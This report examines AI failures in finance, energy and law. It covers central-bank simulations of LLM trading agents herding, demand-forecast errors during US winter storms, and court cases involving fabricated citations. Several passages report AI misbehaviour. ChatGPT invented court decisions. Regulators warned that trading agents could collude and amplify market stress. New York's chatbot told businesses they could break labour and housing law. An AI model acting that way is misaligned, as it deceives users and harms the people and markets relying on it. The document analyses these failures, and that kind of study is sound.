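The Bank is using simulations to find the conditions under which AI trading agents behave alike and could make a market crisis worse. Breeden described the work in an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, which rejected the committee's criticism that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. The Bank is also preparing broader scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and financial markets, to use in its stress tests, which examine whether the financial system could withstand a severe shock. In October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

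The Bank is running the herding study, Project Logos, with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an agent-based model, a simulation that shows the combined result of many artificial investors making their own decisions. Some investors follow fixed rules and others use large language models. Under controlled conditions, the researchers will compare how the two groups divide their money between investments. They will also examine how the language models interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make the models' decisions more or less alike.

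The comparison with fixed rules is useful because investors who receive the same bad news may sell together whatever technology they use. If the language models sell together more often than the rule-based investors in otherwise identical markets, the news alone can't explain the difference. Researchers could then vary how many investors share a model. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a similar approach in an experimental market for a risky asset whose underlying value the researchers controlled. They ran some markets with only copies of one model and others with different models competing. Only the traders' orders set the price, so any bubble or crash had to come from their behaviour.

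Project Logos has not yet published results. BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026, with a report and a proof of concept planned, and Business Quarter mentioned the study in late November but reported no findings. According to the project's poster, researchers want to examine how the models amplify stress and whether interventions change their behaviour.

Breeden suggests exploring interventions such as having developers include market stability in the goals they give agents, or having exchanges use an equivalent of circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall. In the example of the ten funds, a halt after the third sale would give people time to see that the original news justified only a 2% fall. But the funds would still have their reasons to sell, so the cascade could resume when trading restarted.

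A simulation can show that herding is possible and which designs encourage it. To estimate how likely herding is in a real market, the Bank would also need to know how many firms use similar models, how much money those models control, and what limits the firms place on them. A simulated investor that trades freely may behave quite differently from a model whose bank caps each order and requires a person to approve large sales.

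### Has AI herding happened yet?

No documented market crisis has yet come from AI systems at many firms acting alike. In April 2026 the Bank of England judged that financial firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed systemic risk. In November its Financial Policy Committee still considered that firms made only limited use of agents in systemically important functions. The Bank is concerned about what could happen as firms give agents more authority, which the committee had already said might increase risks quickly.

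An October 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA shows how much authority firms have given their agents so far. Business Quarter reports these shares of the firms that answered the full survey:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Taking actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

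These figures are counts of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control. They also cover all kinds of work, and a firm might give an agent considerable autonomy to sort emails but not let it trade. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In November, traders quoted in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would protect their jobs for a while. Traders have an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the Bank's assessment of current use.

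That assessment may not hold for long. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned the same month that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify market swings and threaten liquidity (the ease with which investors can buy and sell). The Bank's November report also cites recent incidents that showed how difficult it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

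If AI herding occurred, investigators might struggle to recognise it, because a price chart would look the same whether ten firms' models shared a fault or the firms had sensibly sold on the same bad news. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to replay the day with different models. That would require the same detailed records as investigating a failure inside one firm, but from all ten firms.

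## Which failures has the energy sector seen, and why are so few on record?

Few AI failures in the energy sector are on public record, and the best-documented ones involve programs that forecast electricity demand. These programs are narrow systems, not frontier models, so their failures show how AI can fail on a power grid but not how often frontier model evaluations miss such failures.

### How a grid operator uses a demand forecast

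A power grid can store little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. A grid operator keeps supply and demand in balance. One operator, PJM, does this for more than 65 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC. It measures demand in megawatts (MW), and a large power station produces about 1,000 MW.

Some power stations can start within minutes but others need a day or two, so the grid operator has to choose many of them in advance. At PJM, electricity suppliers bid for the next day's power in a market that closes at 11 a.m. If the stations selected in that market wouldn't cover PJM's own demand forecast plus a reserve, PJM then orders more to be ready.

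When a demand forecast is too low, grid operators may notice too late to start the slower power stations. Customers can also pay for stations that nobody needed if the forecast is too high. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy told S&P Global (2023) that grid operators typically overestimate demand because this leaves them with more stations ready.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott brought severe cold to much of North America just before Christmas 2022. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), the forecast peak was 126,968 MW for 23 December and 121,723 MW for 24 December, but the actual peaks were 136,010 MW and 131,113 MW. Both forecasts were about 7% too low, a shortfall of more than 9,000 MW each day, which is the output of roughly nine large power stations. Grid operators usually aim for an error of no more than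 3%.

Other operators made similar mistakes. S&P Global reported a 9% error in peak forecasts at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs a grid in the central US, and a 5.5% error at neighbouring MISO. Power Magazine reported that federal investigators found one operator's day-ahead forecast was as much as 11.6% too low.

The operators attributed their errors mainly to a lack of comparable weather in their data. PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which included nothing as cold, and the temperature fell more sharply than it had in at least ten years. The holiday added to the uncertainty, since demand normally drops when schools and businesses close. SPP said it had too little historical data on extreme wind chill, and that its models may have allowed for snow and ice that never came. MISO found no December day in its records with temperatures close to those expected.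 New England's operator, by contrast, forecast its peak accurately. Its weather was probably closer to normal, and New Englanders depend less on electricity for heating.

Of these forecasts, only PJM's clearly used machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data. Almost three years before the storm, *Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Anastasio, 2020) described PJM's set of neural networks, a type of machine learning, alongside programs that look for similar past days. PJM (2023) called its hourly forecast one of its first applications of machine learning. SPP used its own systems and others from General Electric and Enverus, but it didn't tell S&P Global what methods they used, so its 9% error can't count as an AI failure.

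PJM's explanation is accurate but omits that PJM chose which years to train on. Sotkiewicz (2023) argued in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* that PJM should have paid attention to the weather and ignored the calendar. A cold day in January 2014 had produced a peak of 136,437 MW, very close to the one on 23 December. Sotkiewicz also listed PJM's ten highest winter peaks. The models had learned from none of them, because all ten came before mid-2019. However, older data has drawbacks, since data centres, rooftop solar panels and new appliances change how demand responds to the weather. A longer history might have improved the forecast for this storm but made forecasts for ordinary days worse.

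PJM's staff also influenced the result, because they adjust the models' output before it becomes the official forecast. On 22 December they raised the forecast peak for the next day from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW, which improved the forecast. On 23 December, demand was at first lower than they had forecast. They attributed this to the holiday and expected the same effect on 24 December, and the official forecast for that day ended up below their preliminary figure of 124,000 MW. The staff had tended to overestimate holiday demand in earlier years and had changed their procedures to correct for it.

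Sotkiewicz's figures show how late the forecast for the morning of 24 December improved:

| When PJM made the forecast | Forecast for 8 a.m. on 24 December | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 5:45 a.m. | 119,745 MW | 8.6% too low |
| 23 December, 5:45 p.m. | 120,177 MW | 8.3% too low |
| 23 December, 11:45 p.m. | 126,155 MW | 3.7% too low |
| 24 December, 5:45 a.m. | 129,244 MW | 1.4% too low |

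Nearly all of the improvement came in the last 14 hours or so, too late for a station that needs a day's notice.

PJM's emergency also involved two errors that a perfect demand forecast would not have corrected. PJM had expected about 158,000 MW to be available on 23 December, which would have left about 22,000 MW to spare even after the forecast error. But by the next morning about 47,000 MW was unavailable, mostly because equipment had frozen or broken down or gas was short. In 92% of cases, plant owners gave PJM less than an hour's notice of an outage or reported it afterwards. PJM also pays some customers to cut their use in an emergency, but on 23 December it got only about 1,100 MW of the 4,336 MW of cuts it expected.

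During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM and SPP both declared emergencies, but conditions improved before either had to cut off customers, according to the federal energy regulator, FERC (2023). Others did cut power, and the rolling blackouts totaled 5,400 MW, according to Utility Dive. Duke Energy's blackouts affected about 500,000 customers in the Carolinas. Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’* reports that a South Carolina regulator's staff found Duke had significantly underestimated demand and had also suffered plant and software failures. Duke's case is the closest of these to a forecasting error that harmed customers, but there is no evidence that its forecast used machine learning.

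### A holiday counted twice

During the same storm, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecast a peak of 67,775 MW for 22 December, but demand reached 73,658 MW. Sixteen days earlier, ERCOT had installed an upgrade to its main forecasting program, made by the software company Itron. ERCOT told S&P Global that the upgraded program counted the effect of holidays twice, which made its forecasts too low.

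Itron denied that its software was at fault. It said it understood that ERCOT hadn't had time to test the upgrade thoroughly, so had relied on other forecasts during the storm. ERCOT's backup, from General Electric, could use only one company's weather forecasts, and an ERCOT forecaster said the backup's errors were higher than Itron's would have been.

The two accounts differ over who was at fault, but both describe a failure that arose when ERCOT added new software to its operation. For example, the program and ERCOT's own settings could each be correct alone but subtract the same holiday effect twice when used together. Running the complete system on past holidays would probably have exposed the double counting before winter. Neither company said whether the program used machine learning, so this is evidence about integration failures in general.

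### The opposite error in January 2026

PJM overestimated demand in Winter Storm Fern. On 22 January 2026 it forecast a record 147,347 MW for the morning of 27 January. *Winter Storm Fern*, an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor, reports that demand stayed below 140,000 MW throughout the storm (Romero Luna, 2026). The forecast mattered five days ahead because of how companies trade gas over a weekend, which meant PJM had to choose gas-fired stations by the morning of 23 January for the whole period up to 27 January.

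Most of this error probably came from the weather forecast. According to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), the effective temperature, which takes account of wind, was 6°F higher on 27 January than forecasters had predicted. PJM had added about 2,000 MW to its demand forecast because it expected the day to be 2°F colder than the previous record day. At that rate, a 6°F error would explain about 6,000 MW of the gap, which was more than 7,000 MW. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the demand models responded reasonably to an inaccurate weather forecast.

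PJM can check this kind of explanation by rerunning its models with the actual weather, which Anastasio says it does every day. Any remaining error must come from the models, the staff's adjustments or something the models had no data about.

Closed schools and offices belong in that last group. PJM has to publish its next-day forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., just before the morning peak. A better model could estimate how likely closures are, but it couldn't know about decisions that nobody had made yet. Even after the announcements, PJM has no single source for them and finds them hard to convert into megawatts. Demand in Texas was also lower than forecast, and ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) gives similar reasons, slightly warmer weather and closures.

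Monthly averages hide errors like these. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gave PJM's average peak-hour error for January as 1.87%, although one day's forecast during the storm was 7.65% too high. After Elliott, the energy consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that forecasts should be judged by their misses rather than their average error.

Overestimating demand is usually safer than underestimating it, but it can be expensive. Over ten days, PJM's stations received $805 million in uplift, which covers costs that their market income doesn't. Romero Luna doesn't attribute this sum to the forecast. PJM also called on stations early in case they failed to start or ran out of fuel, and Romero Luna blames much of the need for this on loose requirements for stations. This caution had benefits, as fuel problems caused about 1,600 MW of outages at the peak of Fern, compared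 with about 9,500 MW at the peak of Elliott.

### When the newer model did better

Machine learning can also prevent errors that older methods make. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian power company, started using deep neural networks to forecast demand in October 2023, after five years of research, and kept two older mathematical models running alongside them. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, the oldest model wrongly predicted the usual drop in demand. An operator had to correct its forecast by 1,500 MW, while the neural networks had correctly predicted no drop, according to Verdict.

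Hydro-Québec reported this example itself, and one day can't show which model is better overall. Sylvain Clermont, the lead author of a case study on the company's use of AI, told Verdict that both kinds of model are fairly accurate on a typical day, and that AI models are starting to do better on unusual ones. That seems to conflict with PJM's experience in Elliott, but how well a neural network handles unusual weather depends partly on whether it has learned from anything similar.

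PJM ran a broader comparison itself, reported in *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024). It trained new models on seven years of data and compared them with its working forecast from April 2023 to May 2024. The best model, which combines many decision trees, reduced the typical error across the whole grid from 1,909 to 1,523 MW in one comparison and from 1,835 to 1,267 MW in another. It was also slightly more accurate than the more elaborate neural networks PJM tried, and much faster.

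The new model improved the forecast in every large zone except Dominion, in Virginia, where data centres were driving up demand. The data centres' average power use there rose from 2,700 MW in 2022 to 3,200 MW in 2023, so patterns from earlier years were out of date. Wu and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the first one's errors. This significantly improved the Dominion forecast and had little effect elsewhere. This was a test on past data, but it shows why an operator needs to check each zone, since the average for the whole grid would have hidden the problem in Dominion.

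### Why the record is thin

The energy sector has few AI failures on record partly because companies have adopted AI cautiously. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists only two current uses of machine learning at the company. One forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual market prices. Hydro-Québec still runs its older models so that staff can investigate when the forecasts disagree. Fewer uses and more checks should mean fewer failures, so the record is probably short in part because few failures have happened.

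The same checks also keep errors out of the record. If an operator corrects a forecast by 1,500 MW and no outage follows, there is no incident for a database to record. Human adjustments also make it harder to assign causes, because the official forecast combines the models' output with the staff's judgement. Readers may also not recognise that AI was involved. In explaining its forecasts during Elliott, PJM referred to an "algorithm" and to "trained" models, and readers would have needed its other presentations to learn that these included neural networks.

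The record probably also overrepresents forecasting failures. PJM publishes both its forecasts and the actual demand, so anyone can calculate the error, but outsiders have no similar way to check a power company's billing software or customer service chatbot.

Secrecy made one failure in Spain difficult to investigate. Spanish electricity suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bill. BOSCO applies fixed rules to data from official records and doesn't use machine learning. In 2019, the transparency group Civio reported that BOSCO was rejecting people who qualified. A program like this can fail because its programmers wrote a rule incorrectly, or because a search of another agency's records finds nothing and the program treats the missing data as grounds for refusal. The second would be an integration failure, and AI systems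 that depend on the same records could fail in the same way. Outsiders would need to see the code to tell which had happened. The government refused to release it, and Civio won the right to see it only in 2025, at Spain's Supreme Court.

Energy companies also rarely have to report that AI contributed to a failure, although there are exceptions, such as New York's reporting rule for utilities. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector. Existing reporting systems could collect this information. In December 2025, for example, PJM added four codes to its outage records to identify why gas supply problems had stopped a station. A similar code could record whether a forecasting model or other AI tool had contributed to an outage.

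Incident databases can make the record look fuller than it is. The OECD's monitor files some entries under energy that are about AI's electricity demand rather than energy companies' use of AI. *AI Data Center Power Surge Threatens US Grid Stability and Consumer Costs*, which the monitor labels a hazard, covers a consultancy's warning about demand from data centres. *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure*, labelled an incident, covers damage to batteries, generators and cooling units from sudden changes in that demand. Better testing of an AI system's answers would not prevent either problem, though both are serious for grids.

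The monitor's labels are also inconsistent. Two newspapers covered the consultancy's warning under the same headline, but the monitor classed one article as background information and the other as a hazard. It classed a third outlet's article on the warning as an incident. Anyone counting energy failures in the monitor would therefore need to read the entries first.

### Failures that engineers anticipate

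Engineers have also described failures they expect from language models on power grids but have not reported seeing. ERCOT warns that these models were trained on little specialised data on power systems, lack safety guardrails and aren't adapted to physical laws. For example, a model might write a convincing plan for rerouting power that would overload a line. A central evaluator could test whether the model can calculate power flows in general, but only the grid operator could check the plan against the lines in service that day. ERCOT still sees language models as promising support tools if experts oversee them.

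Stewart and colleagues expect early adopters to suffer from poor installations and immature products. Large utilities can try several tools on their own test systems, but small ones often buy a finished product and lack the bargaining power to have it changed, even though models work best when tuned to the place where they will run. A supplier may also go out of business and leave a utility with a tool that nobody maintains.

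Some of these products are already available. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a US electricity supplier, offers other rural cooperatives its own generative AI system, VoltWrite, which field inspectors can use through augmented-reality glasses. Stewart and colleagues report no failure of VoltWrite. But if many small utilities relied on one such product, a single fault could affect all of them at once, as in the example of ten investment firms with the same model.

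Stewart and colleagues recommend matching safeguards to the harm an error could do. A utility can largely automate reports to customers about their energy use. Equipment that disconnects part of the grid to protect it may need a conventional backup and a way for staff to take over. But staff can take over only if they still know how the grid works, and Stewart and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could erode that knowledge.

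## What has gone wrong with AI in legal work?

AI failures in legal work are much easier to find than those in the energy sector, because opposing lawyers look up each other's sources and judges publish their decisions. Most recorded failures involve citations to earlier court decisions, which lawyers use to support their arguments. Language models sometimes invent these decisions, including the judges, dates and quotations. Lawyers call these inventions hallucinations, a term that also covers other false content from AI.

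### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to show that bankruptcy proceedings could pause that limit. He had always practised in state courts and didn't know this area of federal law, so he asked ChatGPT for help.

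ChatGPT made up several court decisions, and Schwartz put them in a filing dated 1 March. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. Castel (2023), the judge, found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that LoDuca had read it for style and looked up none of the cases. In mid-March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, but neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the filing.

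The court also searched for the cases without success, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had tried and failed to find the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but didn't tell the court. He later testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was finding the case somewhere and "just never thought it could be made up". LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then submitted excerpts of all but one of the supposed decisions.

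A careful reader could have spotted the problem in those excerpts. *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's claim that he was refused a seat on an overbooked flight. Its docket number belonged to a different case, and it cited other decisions that didn't exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

The lawyers began to admit the truth only on 25 May, after the court had ordered one of them to explain why it shouldn't punish him. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that in June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel based the finding of bad faith on what the lawyers did after the warnings, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth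 in March or April. The court also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

### The English ruling in Ayinde

In April 2025 an English judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, dealt with five fictitious cases cited in a claim against the London Borough of Haringey. The claimant's solicitors had called them "cosmetic errors". According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), Ritchie couldn't determine whether AI had produced the cases, but he referred the legal team to its regulators and ordered it to pay costs because putting fake cases before a court was improper whatever their source.

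Two senior judges then considered the case together with another, against Qatar National Bank, in the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). They decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers responsible. But they said that heads of barristers' chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI, as New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports. In future cases, the court will ask whether they did. Castel had held the lawyers' firm jointly responsible, but the English judges went further by telling organisations what they must do beforehand.

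### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. A case normally qualifies only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, although Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database doesn't include fake citations that were caught before filing or never noticed. The United States is overrepresented because its court records are easier to search.

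Most entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate collection of 100 confirmed and suspected incidents, provisionally attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. These shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

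The trend is less clear than the total. By 27 July 2026 the database had 668 US cases from that year, compared with 524 from all of 2025. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) described this as rapid acceleration. But Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 show a fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with only 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

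This fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more cases. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after that. The third quarter would need 86 more cases to match the first quarter's current count.

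The number of people who could make this mistake has also grown. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites research finding that people representing themselves, excluding prisoners, accounted for about 11% of US federal civil filings from 2005 to 2022 and 16.8% in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but this is difficult to prove. If fake citations are falling while more people file without lawyers, the rate per filing is falling faster than the total.

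### Is the model or the user at fault?

Inventing a citation is a model error, and central evaluators can measure it. They could ask a model for court decisions on a thousand legal questions and check that each one exists. But an invented decision reaches a judge only if nobody checks it first, and a test of the model alone can't measure whether anybody does.

Suppose a model invents one citation in 200, and a lawyer uses it to write a brief with 20 citations. If the errors are independent and nobody checks, the chance that the brief contains at least one fake is:

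1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 ≈ 9.5%

If the lawyer's firm looks up every citation and catches 98% of the fakes, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 0.2%. Without checking, the chance would be that low only if the model invented just one citation in 10,000.

The failure in *Mata* would not have happened if the model had responded that it could not identify any relevant decisions, or if the lawyer had looked up the ones it supplied. The model's response and the lawyer's failure to check it both contributed, and people disagree about which matters more.

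Courts mostly blame the lawyer. Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. A lawyer who signs a document without looking up its sources has skipped a basic part of the job, whatever the model's error rate.

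The argument for blaming the model is that it presented an invented case in a form that people have good reason to trust. *Varghese* named a court and three real judges, and had a citation in the standard format. Schwartz wrongly believed that ChatGPT couldn't invent a case, but a developer could have expected users to make that mistake. The argument is stronger for people without a lawyer. They can look up whether a decision exists, but they may not know that they need to, or be able to judge whether it helps them.

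For lawyers, failing to check the citations is the more serious fault, because checking was their duty and easy to do. For everyone else, more of the responsibility falls on the model and the product around it. A company could prevent many of these failures, even if the model kept inventing cases, by having software look up each citation before showing it to the user.

Some users may get AI answers without choosing to consult a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

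Courts can be more forgiving when the source seemed trustworthy. In January 2026 a US court refused to impose sanctions over a non-existent case that came from Bloomberg Law, a professional research service. According to Charlotin, the court considered the error inadvertent and neither reckless nor in bad faith.

### Orders that judges withdrew

In 2025, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors. Both later confirmed that their staff had used AI, as ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports. According to MeriTalk, Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order.

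Neals's ruling concerned a securities lawsuit. A law school intern had used generative AI, and Neals attributed the draft's release to "human error", according to Reuters (2025). FedScoop reports that both drafts went onto the public docket before anyone had reviewed them. Neals issued a corrected opinion in August with the same result, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes, so the errors don't seem to have changed who won that stage of the case.

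The consequences can be greater when the error is in the ruling itself. According to Charlotin's database, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. The other side and the judge have a chance to catch an invented case in a lawyer's brief, but if the decision-maker's own staff introduce the error, the parties may not see it until the ruling is out.

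Judge Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley releases judges’ responses owning up to AI use*. Judge Neals banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft rulings and also added more levels of review. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Neals said the intern's law school already prohibited AI in internships, so an earlier ban had failed to prevent its use. Wingate's printed copies let anyone see whether the staff found the cases. They would also catch a fake citation that came from a tired clerk or one of the parties rather than from AI.

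### A law firm with written rules

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had the kind of policies the English judges asked for. It required its lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and tracked who had finished them. In its office manual, the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". It also had separate rules for reviewing legal citations.

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found inaccurate citations in it, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Nine days after the motion, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner wrote to the judge to apologise, acknowledging that AI had invented some of the material, that staff hadn't followed the firm's AI policies, and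 that the citation review had missed the errors.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections across several documents, including fixes to wrong page and volume numbers and to quotations that weren't in the cases. The firm attributed some of the errors at least partly to manual mistakes. It doesn't name the AI tool in the quoted parts of its letter, so readers can't tell how often that tool makes such errors.

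The firm's policy would have worked if its lawyers had followed it, but nothing in the process stopped the motion when they didn't. Above the Law suggests that lawyers may check less carefully when AI has already done more of the work. That would be automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, though one incident can't show that it happened here. Penda Health's clinicians resolved more warnings once managers coached them and tracked what they did. Recording who checked each citation could help a law firm in a similar way.

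### Tools made for lawyers

Legal research companies have tried to prevent invented citations by using a search program to supply the language model with relevant passages from real decisions. This method, which the bank's assistant also used, is called retrieval-augmented generation. Casetext described it as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

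*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) tested these promises by putting legal questions to GPT-4, a general model, and to three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they collected the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

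The three commercial tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was better than GPT-4 but far short of what was advertised. The definition of hallucination was broad, so these rates don't mean that up to a third of answers contained an invented case. The comparison with GPT-4 also can't show exactly how much the search program helped, because the companies' systems are closed and may differ from GPT-4 in other ways.

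The study is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers had published its rates by May 2024, and both the models and the products have changed since then. But the study appeared in a journal in 2025, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes the rates in the present tense.

More recent court decisions show that professional tools haven't eliminated the problem. Charlotin's entries for 28 April 2026 alone include a lawyer who filed one fabricated case after using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, and another who filed three after using a LexisNexis assistant. Vaquill AI reports that a federal appeals court warned that month that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

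These decisions can't be used to calculate an error rate, and most don't identify the tool. Vaquill AI found that 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers named one. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often because more lawyers use it. Lawyers may also name several tools without anyone establishing which one made the mistake.

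### Real cases that don't support the argument

An AI tool that searches real court decisions can still misstate what they decided. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a tenant may stop paying rent when the heating breaks. The tool's search program finds a decision in which the judge summarises the tenant's argument that this is allowed, then rejects it two pages later. If the program gives the model only the summary, the model may cite the decision as proof that the tenant can stop paying. The case name, court and page number would all be correct, even though the judge ruled the opposite.

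The search program caused this error by cutting the passage too short, although a better model might have identified the passage as only one side's argument. In other cases, the model may misread a decision even when the search program finds all of it.

Looking up the citation won't reveal the mistake. As Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains, the case exists, passes a citation check, and may look relevant to someone who skims it. Charlotin's database separates several kinds of error, which need different checks:

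| Error | What a lawyer must do to find it |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation |
| False quotation from a real case | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| Real case cited for something it doesn't support | Read the relevant part of the decision |
| Case that a later court overturned | Check what later courts decided |

These subtler errors aren't new. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers complained that the few cases they could find didn't support the points Schwartz cited them for. But such errors may now make up more of the problem. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem often appears as false quotations or statements of law. A fall in invented cases could therefore overstate the improvement, since judges and opposing lawyers need much longer to find a misread case than an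 invented one.

### New York City's business chatbot

In 2023 New York City introduced its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's Azure AI platform, to help business owners deal with local rules. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it misstated the law. It told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who use government housing vouchers, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot*.

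City officials had known that a chatbot could cause such trouble. The commissioner for small business services mentioned in a recorded panel discussion that an Air Canada chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said, "That can't happen to government." But The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024) reports that the city left its own chatbot online after the journalists published their findings. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

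The wrong answers alone don't show whether the model misread the local law or the system gave it the wrong page. If the city's own lawyers had checked the chatbot's answers to a few dozen questions about tips, rent and wages, they would probably have found the problem before launch, whatever its cause. A general test of legal knowledge might have missed it, because few such tests cover one city's rules for landlords and shopkeepers.

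The city, not the model, was responsible for keeping the chatbot online after the journalists published its errors. Users also had less protection against wrong answers than a court has against fake citations. A shopkeeper who asks about workers' tips has no opposing lawyer to check the answer, and may learn it was wrong only when a worker complains.

Zohran Mamdani announced in January 2026, the month he became mayor, that the city would shut the chatbot down. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) notes that building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Mamdani presented the closure mainly as a way to save money, almost two years after the journalists had shown that the chatbot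 was telling businesses to break the law.

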